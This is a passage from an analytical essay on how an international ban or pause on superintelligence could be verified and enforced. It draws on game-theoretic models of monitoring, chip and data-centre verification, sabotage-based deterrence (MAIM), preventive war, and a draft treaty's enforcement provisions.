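Each state also has to prefer the monitored pause to an open race. Pausing together gives each state a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, and monitoring lowers that payoff by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. An agreement is possible only if the rate that deters cheating is below this ceiling. The two rates are equal when states have 6.89 months to respond to a breakout. With less time, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring than either state will accept.

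The standard of deterrence here is low, because a state that broke out anyway at the 32% level would succeed 68% of the time. By the same formulas, reducing that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost a government 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. The most monitoring both states would pay for gives only a 49% chance of detection over 12 months. A government that relied on this agreement would be relying more on its estimate of the rival's payoffs than on its inspectors. Monitoring also doesn't rule out a race, since both states still advance after signing if each expects the other to.

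### The shrinking response window

Gan measures the response window by how long a follower would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In his scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, but it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer.

A pause stops research on more capable systems, but companies can keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out in the second year of the agreement starts from the same capability as on the first day but with far more computing power, so it catches up sooner.

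| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so after month 18.9 the agreement is worth less than racing once the cost of inspections is counted. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but neither state would pay for them. A fixed standard of inspection fails for the same reason. Inspections that take ten months to detect a breakout are fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two states hasn't changed.

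The next table shows how the last date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart after a finding | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
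| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never possible |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

(At half the monitoring cost, the range ends at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would then finish before a breakout could succeed.)

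Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In the main scenario, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to keep up, and inspectors check that it does, the simulated risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the pause in his game, which raises its payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement can work with a window of 5.4 months.

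A pause is harder to maintain between similar rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating requires 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make this agreement possible too. If the rivals are already equal, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, so the pause can last only if a short lead isn't enough to win.

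These dates depend on judgements. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Doubling the price of monitoring eliminates an agreement that would otherwise last a year and a half, and nobody has measured that price. The direction of the effect is more dependable. The time to respond shrinks if a cheater's computing power grows during a pause, so it would shrink more slowly under a treaty that limited the stock of chips as well as the research.

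Treating a breakout as a real threat also assumes that a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example as a military advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6.

The inspectors in Gan's model also never raise false alarms, and neither do those in Coe and Vaynman's. If inspectors had a 1% chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach, and each report ended the agreement, a 36-month pause would have a 30% chance of collapsing even if both states complied.

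### When the threat to resume is empty

Deterrence in this game depends on a threat to resume development. That threat is not credible if a state fears the technology enough to ban it even if others do not, as the conditions for a dominant ban showed.

In Gan's baseline, the value of survival, *Y*, is 1. With his other numbers unchanged, a state's threat to resume development if its rival breaks the ban stops being credible once the state's *Y* exceeds 3. Suppose the leader's *Y* is 5 and the follower's is 1. The follower knows that the leader won't resume, so it expects a payoff of 3.2 from breaking out and 2.5 from complying, and it breaks out. These payoffs would be the same even if inspectors could report the breach within a day. This problem doesn't arise in a stag hunt, because each state by definition prefers to develop if its rival does.

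Gan finds the same problem when he uses the risks from his simulation, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. The leader's threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and until then no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. By month 10.4, the burden of monitoring exceeds what the states gain from the agreement, so the agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

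A safer technology doesn't solve the problem. If the risk from development at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a race between the two states would carry a 28% risk. The threat to resume would be credible from the first day, but the pause would be worth so little that the states would pay for monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

Better inspections alone would not help a frightened state that faces a bolder one. The frightened state would need a penalty it could impose without joining the race.

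### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but leaves out what else inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman do the opposite, treating the budget for inspections as negligible compared with the cost of arms and war. They ask why states so seldom prove their compliance by letting a rival inspect them. An inspection meant to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show the inspectors how to attack it.

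In their model, one state may arm, and the other may monitor it and respond with arms or war. Leaving out a discount factor close to one, the first state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that the monitor detects work that hasn't yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of trying. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new arms than if its rival punished it. *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding arms and war, and the monitoring state can use this value to reward compliance. Success becomes visible at once, so the expression in brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light.

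With invented values of *S* = 5, *G* = 20 and *k* = 0.5, the chance of detection must be at least 22% if the chance of success is 10%, and nearly 63% if the chance of success is 20%. A technology that a cheater can finish quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some imperfect level of monitoring would always be enough to sustain a ban, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspections can also reveal information that strengthens the monitoring state, which may then gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal. If the monitoring state in the second example would rather attack once inspections were open enough to detect 50% of violations, no level of openness would satisfy both sides.

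Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use these inspections to help overthrow it. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier nuclear work, so the United States couldn't rely on its own intelligence and took the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. A state can therefore refuse inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide.

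Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without them. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most cold-war agreements also covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own, and the two sides accepted inspections only when they thought the exposure would be mild. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure is the total spent by the states in these rivalries, and doesn't show how much of it better inspections would have prevented.

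In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states may arm, as they could under an AI ban. A later book by Vaynman adds domestic politics to the explanation. Leadership changes or social unrest make states less certain of each other. These events can make agreements possible, with light monitoring between rivals that had relied on informal understandings and intensive monitoring between those that had expected deception.

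What a treaty forbids also affects how much an inspection exposes. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, whereas a small team could assemble weapons quickly at any of many military bases. Large-scale AI training is closer to producing the material. Inspections also threaten a government less when civilian firms own the sites, so a state that moved its most advanced AI work into military facilities would make a ban harder to verify.

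### Whether AI is in a "dead zone"

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between a technology's civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and it spreads through the whole economy. Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche, so inspectors at a power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors of a general-purpose AI model, however, might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that proposals for an AI version of the IAEA are "fundamentally flawed."

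One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, or run them on special hardware and isolated networks. They might also share military AI only with states that did the same. Companies would join to gain access to government markets. The cartel would regulate how states adopt AI, but members could still develop AGI.

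The cartel also depends on assumptions that many supporters of a superintelligence ban reject. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach major milestones at about the same time, and assume getting AGI first won't allow a state to eliminate its adversaries. In a note, they accept that a large or lasting secret advantage could make any agreement impossible. Gan similarly finds that nearly equal rivals, like those Vaynman and Volpe expect, could sustain a pause only if a short lead was not decisive.

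Their objection is weaker against a complete ban on superintelligence than against rules for military AI. Under a complete ban, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is carrying out a large training run, but not whether the project is civilian or military, because the treaty forbids both. Secrecy remains a problem, however, because the chips that could train a forbidden system also serve customers and hold their owners' secrets.

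### Checking chips and data centres

Proposals for verification concentrate on computing hardware, usually called compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that advanced development needs large clusters of chips, which outsiders can detect and inspectors can measure, and that governments can deny others access to chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore limits the number of calculations in a training run, and relies on tracking chips and checking what they do.

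Locating the chips is the easier task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech method that states could adopt immediately, in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Later chips might have a built-in mechanism that reports their location, which would reduce the need for visits.

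Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let inspectors measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun an operator's declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. If these methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Switching them off is crude, but a chip without power can't train anything, and inspectors can confirm that it is off without seeing its owner's code.

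States that want to keep using existing AI services need a finer test, one that distinguishes running an approved model from training a new one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this with devices that record data passing through a data centre's network. The operator would commit to these records in advance, and inspectors would later examine a random sample on isolated computers. In a forum version of the proposal, the author expects that totals such as the share of computing used for training would not be enough.

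Other proposals build the checks into the chips. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor attached to each AI chip. It could provide verifiable information about what the chip has done and limit what the chip can do. Rivals that didn't trust each other's designs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

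Someone would also have to test the finished devices, because a state might tamper with them at the factory. If inspectors examine a fraction *p* of them in detail, the chance of sampling at least one of *n* compromised devices is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one device in a thousand is sampled, a state that tampers with 1,000 devices has a 63% chance of having at least one examined. For a state that tampers with about 380, the chance is 32%. If the examination finds the flaw, that matches the level that deterred cheating in Gan's baseline. Sampling works best against a secret training run, which needs many chips. Stealing a powerful model may require only one compromised device, and the same sample has a 0.1% chance of including it.

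Much of this equipment still has to be built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre development within a few years if they made a serious effort, including designing and installing special hardware. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still lists a fully verifiable data centre among its recommendations, along with shared hardware for testing and prizes for verification technology. Governments could begin counting chips now, but no treaty has tested the engineering forecasts for verifying what the chips do.

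### Plan A and the clock

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines many of these methods in one scenario, Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both sides declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also spread power over AI across more companies and countries.

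*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a case that monitoring a ban is feasible. About 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are right, money would be a minor obstacle, and states would resist because of what inspectors might see.

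According to the summary, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the declared ones. This is more convincing while the declared projects are still advancing than during the pause, when the frontier stands still. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing would, yet the follower catches up in 12 months because it learns so much from the leader. If its research ran a quarter slower, equivalent to about 1% of the leader's computing, it would need 13.5 months. A small hidden project could therefore matter if it had access to the leader's knowledge, which the open research required by Plan A might make easier to get.

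The planned pause is also much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, and Gan presents his condition as a test that Plan A must pass. The plan addresses the problem directly by requiring the states to destroy the computing power they have added since the agreement began if it breaks down. They would do this using switches that each side's rival controls or by placing new data centres in other countries. A cheater would then lose the extra chips that make a late breakout faster, except for any it had hidden. But a government would have to give its rival the ability to disable much of its computing power, which is a far greater concession than admitting inspectors.

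### Software in autonomous weapons

Few of these checks work for autonomous weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets can look the same as one that waits for an operator's approval. An army could show inspectors software that requires approval, then replace it when a war began with software that doesn't. Most proposals for tracking chips also don't cover the computers inside such weapons. Aarne and Petrie, for example, focus on the most powerful chips in data centres.

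Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make the problem worse. Armies quickly turned commercial drones into weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and better software could shorten such conversions from months to hours. Autonomous ships and aircraft may also lack the crew compartments that helped observers identify crewed ones. The proposed watermarks would help a state show which of its systems are military, but a state hiding autonomous software would leave the watermark out.

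Lower stakes partly make up for this. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a breach changes the balance of power less. A few hidden autonomous drones would likewise matter far less than a secret superintelligence project. That advantage disappears if an army can make thousands of permitted drones autonomous with one software update.

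Governments might do better to limit something that inspectors or satellites can check, such as the number of armed drones or their range. The interwar powers did this when they restricted large warships but not armies or air forces. Such a treaty would also restrict drones under human control, so armies that already depend on those would have much more to lose by signing it.

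## How a ban could be enforced

No court or police force can make a state stop breaking a ban, so other states have to respond. Their response deters a breach only if it leaves the offender worse off than compliance would. They must also still want to respond after the breach, when punishing the offender may hurt them too. If they wouldn't, their threat isn't credible, however severe the penalty. A state that fears the technology too much to join a race can't credibly threaten to resume its own work, so it needs some other penalty.

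### Resuming the race

Suppose two states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each bans the technology until the other breaks out, and then both race permanently. In each round, a state gets *C* if both ban, *T* if it breaks out alone and *R* if both race. It values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. δ reflects both the state's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

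Keeping the ban is worth *C*/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking out is worth *T* once and *R* in every later round, or *T* + δ*R*/(1 − δ). The ban therefore holds when

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

Gan's illustrative payoffs were 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for a mutual ban and 1.0 for a race. If states received these amounts every round, a state would comply only if it gave the next round's payoffs a weight of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A government that sees an 80% chance of another round and discounts the future by 5% per round has a weight of 0.76, so it would comply. A leader who cares only about payoffs received in office, and has a 30% chance of remaining in office next round, would break out.

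One round of racing is enough to deter cheating if states give the next round a weight of at least 0.47, because the race lowers the offender's payoff by 1.5 and cheating gained it only 0.7. Both states can then return to the ban. This threat fails if the ban has a fixed end date. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, cheating can't be punished later, so both states cheat. Since they will cheat in the last round anyway, the threat of a race can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A pause that ends when researchers meet a safety standard avoids this problem because nobody knows the end date in advance.

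All of this assumes that the victim of a breakout can still punish it. Suppose instead that a breakout has a probability *z* of being decisive, in which case the winner gets *T* in every later round and the loser can do nothing about it. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − C) / [(1 − z)(T − R)]

| Chance that a breakout is decisive | Weight on the future needed to keep the ban |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 |
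| 25% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 65% | 0.91 |
| 70% | No weight is enough |

Even a perfectly patient state would break out if its chance of escaping timely detection were above about 68%. This matches the limit in Gan's inspection game, where inspectors had to catch at least 32% of breakouts in time. Patience can't replace timely detection, because a state that expects to win outright doesn't fear punishment in later rounds.

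A ban on autonomous weapons is easier to enforce because if one army secretly fielded them, its enemy could usually field its own afterwards. The first army might still win a battle or a campaign, and the danger would be greatest in a short war that ended before the enemy could respond.

### What the other penalties change

The next table compares the main instruments, using Gan's payoffs.

| Instrument | Effect on a state that breaks the ban | When other states would want to use it |
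|---|---|---|
| Resumed development | It gets 1.0 instead of 3.2 if the response comes in time | They prefer a race to waiting |
| Trade sanctions | It loses trade | The pressure is likely to make it stop |
| Chip controls | It loses trade, and its project slows down | The delay is worth more to them than the lost sales |
| Sabotage | Its project is less likely to succeed | The delay is worth the risk of retaliation |
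| Military force | Its project is less likely to succeed, and it suffers the damage of war | They fear its success more than a war |

A sanction must reduce the offender's payoff by at least 0.7 to cancel the gain from a successful breakout. If only states that comply with the ban impose such sanctions, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which both the ban and a race are stable. The race is stable because two states that both develop the technology have nobody to punish them.

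Whether a state would carry out a threat of sanctions depends on what they could still achieve. In Gan's game, a state that waits while its rival develops gets a payoff of 0.6, and it would get 2.5 if the rival returned to the ban. If sanctions have a 10% chance of bringing that about, they are worth 0.19 to the state that imposes them, so it won't impose them if the lost trade would reduce its payoff by more than that. Chip controls are more credible because they slow the project even if the offender never gives in. But they do little against a state that makes its own chips or has already stockpiled them.

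Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists tariffs, restrictions on financial transactions, visa revocations and full trade embargoes as penalties for states that violate agreed safety standards. He recommends that many states impose them together, and would add rewards such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI. He doesn't mention that the threat to withdraw a reward after a breach is easy to believe, because withdrawing it saves the giver money.

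For extreme cases, Brundage proposes that a coalition of complying states threaten security measures. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the offender has violated standards. A state threatened for a violation knows what it must do to avoid an attack, whereas a state that fears a strike merely for being ahead does not.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence based on sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would disable the rival's project before it succeeded, and might do so by covertly degrading training runs or physically damaging infrastructure. No state would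 then try for a monopoly, because each would expect the others to sabotage the attempt.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of preemptive sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that the saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, since a state that expects somebody to disrupt its project has a reason not to start.

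In 2025 three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that a state would lose its programme whether it halted the work or a rival destroyed it, so it might carry on and hope to escape sabotage. How much this objection matters can be worked out from the inspection formula in the previous section by replacing the chance of detection with the chance of successful sabotage. If a state whose project fails is no worse off than one that never started, only sabotage that is certain to succeed will deter it. If wasted investment and damage leave it 0.7 worse off, as much as it would gain from a successful breakout in Gan's game, a 50% chance of successful sabotage is enough.

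Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state must spend heavily to protect its data centres, which leaves less for research. It may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it keeps going after several warnings, its rivals learn what it intends. These effects would slow a breakout, but the members of a ban that relied on the threat would have to keep sabotaging the offender, perhaps for years.

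### Whether states would carry out the sabotage

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the other objections he and his colleagues raised. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in what the three researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

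Hendrycks and Khoja dispute that the targets are hard to attack. They argue that frontier development needs data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground, that its supply chains are fragile, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Whether this answers Mazarr depends on how much damage a state needs to do. Delaying one project by six months takes far less damage than destroying a country's AI industry, but a ban may have to last much longer than six months.

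They also propose a threshold they call intelligence recursion, which begins when AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, so rivals would have time to act. They add that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

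This example leaves out mistaken attacks. If states can't tell a breach from permitted work, they will sometimes sabotage a rival that has complied. Suppose an attack does 0.7 in damage to its target whether or not the target has broken the ban. If complying states are never attacked, a 50% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter a breakout. If a complying state faces a 20% chance of attack, the chance of successful sabotage against an offender has to rise to 60%. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress as a central weakness of MAIM, and a treaty with inspectors would reduce that difficulty. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute behind the draft treaty, concludes that MAIM as currently proposed doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a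 credible threat of punishment.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assumes the United States is the leader and gives rough probabilities for three steps in the argument. The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
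| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |
| All three happen | About 25% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney says the steps affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and the United States may not race openly if it expects China to attack and itself to back down. China could also more easily persuade the United States to slow down if it offered to stop too, since sabotaging a rival while racing ahead would look like an attempt to win. The threat of sabotage would then lead to a mutual ban. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect deterrence to push rivals towards inspections and enforceable agreements.

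Protecting AI projects from sabotage makes this kind of enforcement harder. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each make its own programme harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. Either approach could lower the risk of war if states never agree to a ban. But if an AI industry can survive sabotage, sabotage is less effective as a penalty for breaking a ban. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work might prefer data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity.

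### Sabotage without a breach

MAIM assumes that a state can avoid sabotage by holding back. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It models the United States and China in a series of games, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

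A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to comply with a ban only if compliance makes sabotage less likely. In the example above, if sabotage were equally likely whether or not a state complied, the state would gain by breaking out unless sabotage was certain. States that rely on sabotage therefore have to show that they can hold back as well as strike. Mazarr's pledge against attacks could help if it applied only to states that kept the ban.

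Root then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the relationship less stable. His finding on repetition seems to conflict with the condition derived earlier, but that condition shows only that patient states can keep a ban. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium. If an advantage from one round carries over to the next, repetition may give each state more reason to get ahead early.

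Root's last model adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These risks can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Each state gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while a state that sabotages alone gets 5 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage is the dominant strategy. But if sabotage by either or both states makes the rivalry more dangerous and lowers each state's payoff by 2, a lone saboteur gets only 3, so a state does better to cooperate with a cooperative rival and get 4. If its rival sabotages, it still does better to sabotage too, because it gets 0 instead of −1. The game is now a stag hunt, so the shared risk makes cooperation possible but not certain.

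### Preventive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to do better by fighting now than by waiting. Suppose two states are in conflict over something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Today, each has an even chance of winning, so a war is worth 30 to either side. One of them is about to build a technology that would reduce the other's chance of winning to 10%. War would then be worth −10 to the weaker state, and the stronger one could impose almost any terms. The state about to fall behind will attack now unless it expects at least 30 from a later settlement. Its rival would rather promise it 40 than fight, but would have no reason to keep the promise after building the technology.

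A ban that both sides can verify solves this problem by stopping the shift in power. A breach is dangerous because it lets the shift resume. A state that detects one has to decide quickly whether it can trust an offender that may soon be too strong to punish.

Suppose an attack could start a war that destroys everything the attacker values. If it doesn't, it has a 50% chance of restoring the ban and otherwise changes nothing. Under Gan's baseline payoffs, a state would attack if it put the chance of such a war below 54%. The threshold is high because the state values survival only a quarter as much as control of the technology, and waiting would leave it with neither control nor safety.

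States have less reason to attack if a lead in AI doesn't bring domination. The political scientist James Fearon argues that it won't in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A state with AGI could safely conquer or fully coerce a nuclear-armed rival only if it could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or block almost every one fired in return. A first strike on submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. A rival facing a perfect missile shield could still retaliate by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country in advance.

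Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength. He therefore concludes that fear of a rival's lead in AGI doesn't justify an arms race or a preemptive attack. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, agrees that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

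In Gan's game, Fearon's argument reduces the value of control, *Z*. If *Z* falls from 4 to 1, a ban becomes the dominant strategy, and the risk of war that would make an attack worthwhile falls from 54% to 26%. His argument also implies that repeated play can again help enforce a ban, because the victim of a breakout that isn't decisive can still respond.

However, nuclear weapons also protect states that break the ban. Fearon points out that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet has not noticeably succeeded in making it stop developing nuclear weapons. Military force could therefore enforce a ban much more easily against a state without nuclear weapons than against the United States, China or Russia. Fearon also says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might escape human control. A government that fears an accident in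 its rival's laboratory more than its rival's victory would still have a reason to attack, because its own nuclear weapons wouldn't protect it from the accident.

Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what decision-makers believe about it. He expects a state to attack preventively only if it has a motive and its rival fails to deter it. China may have no motive, because it could let American firms build AGI, copy their work and put the technology to better use.

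Mueller doubts that threatening retaliation in kind would deter states that are behind. Such a state might gladly lose some of its own AI industry in exchange for crippling the leader's. The leader would then have to threaten something else the weaker state valued, and that threat might be less credible. If an attacker expects its sabotage to go undetected, no threat of retaliation will deter it.

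### When only one state wants the ban

Enforcement is hardest when one state's dominant strategy is to ban and the other's is to permit. In the next table, both states face Gan's baseline risks, but the leader values survival at 10 and the follower values it at 1. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower bans | Follower permits |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader bans** | 10.6, 2.5 | 7.8, 3.2 |
| **Leader permits** | 10.4, 0.6 | 6.4, 1.0 |

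The leader bans the technology and the follower permits it. Better inspections of the leader wouldn't help, because the follower already knows that the leader will keep the ban. This is why the follower can develop the technology safely ahead of any competitor. The follower also prefers this outcome to a mutual ban, so it has no reason to sign a treaty that offers only a mutual ban.

The leader can't credibly threaten to race permanently, since that would lower its own payoff from 7.8 to 6.4. In a repeated game, though, it might race briefly. Suppose the follower returns to the ban only after the leader has raced for one round. Compared with never responding, the leader loses 1.4 in that round and gains 2.8 in every later round in which the ban holds. If the ban then lasts, a leader that puts a weight of at least one third on the future is willing to do this. As before, a follower with a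 weight of at least 0.47 is deterred. But a race in Gan's baseline has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would have to accept that risk to restore a ban it wanted for safety. The threat would also be useless if the breakout was decisive.

A payment may work better. The follower needs something worth 0.7 in each round, and the leader should be willing to give up as much as 2.8, measured in its own payoffs. The leader could stop paying after a breach without hurting itself. It would still need inspectors in the follower's territory, though the follower would hardly need any in the leader's. A payment might also tempt other states to start projects just to be paid to stop.

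The leader could respond to a breach with sabotage instead of racing, but because it fears catastrophe, it also fears the war that sabotage might start. On the assumptions used earlier, it would attack the follower's project only if it put the chance of an all-destroying war below 15%. The limit for a state with the follower's values would be 54%. If the leader thought the project had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 20%, its own limit would rise to 37%. The follower would break the ban in this case only if it thought the danger was lower, because at 50% it would rather keep the ban. A shared scientific assessment of the danger might therefore prevent the breach.

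### Who would enforce the draft agreement

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines most of these instruments. An executive council led by the United States and China would govern it and could admit other powerful states. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and the inputs needed to make them. They could use economic sanctions and visa bans to pressure states that refused to join, and could disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

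The draft agreement assumes that the United States and China are in a stag hunt. Scher and colleagues describe a coalition that is "very ASI-concerned", and they treat assurance that nobody has a secret project as a key aim of the agreement. The draft also allows for reluctant third countries to be in a prisoner's dilemma or even deadlock, in which they need rewards or coercion to stay out of ASI development. A joint American and Chinese threat would be credible against most of these countries, because both governments would want to stop a project that endangered them and could share the burden of doing so.

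The agreement would be much weaker if either the United States or China saw the game differently. Smaller states could hardly force either of them to stop, so each would have to enforce the ban against the other. If one broke the agreement, the other would have to choose between joining a race, imposing sanctions on a major economy, and attempting sabotage against a nuclear power. If only one were sufficiently worried about superintelligence, they would be in the asymmetric game, and the worried state would probably have to offer the other something in return for its restraint. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

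The draft answers one objection to MAIM by setting specific limits, so a government could point to a violation instead of guessing when its rival was close to superintelligence. It prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It also bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

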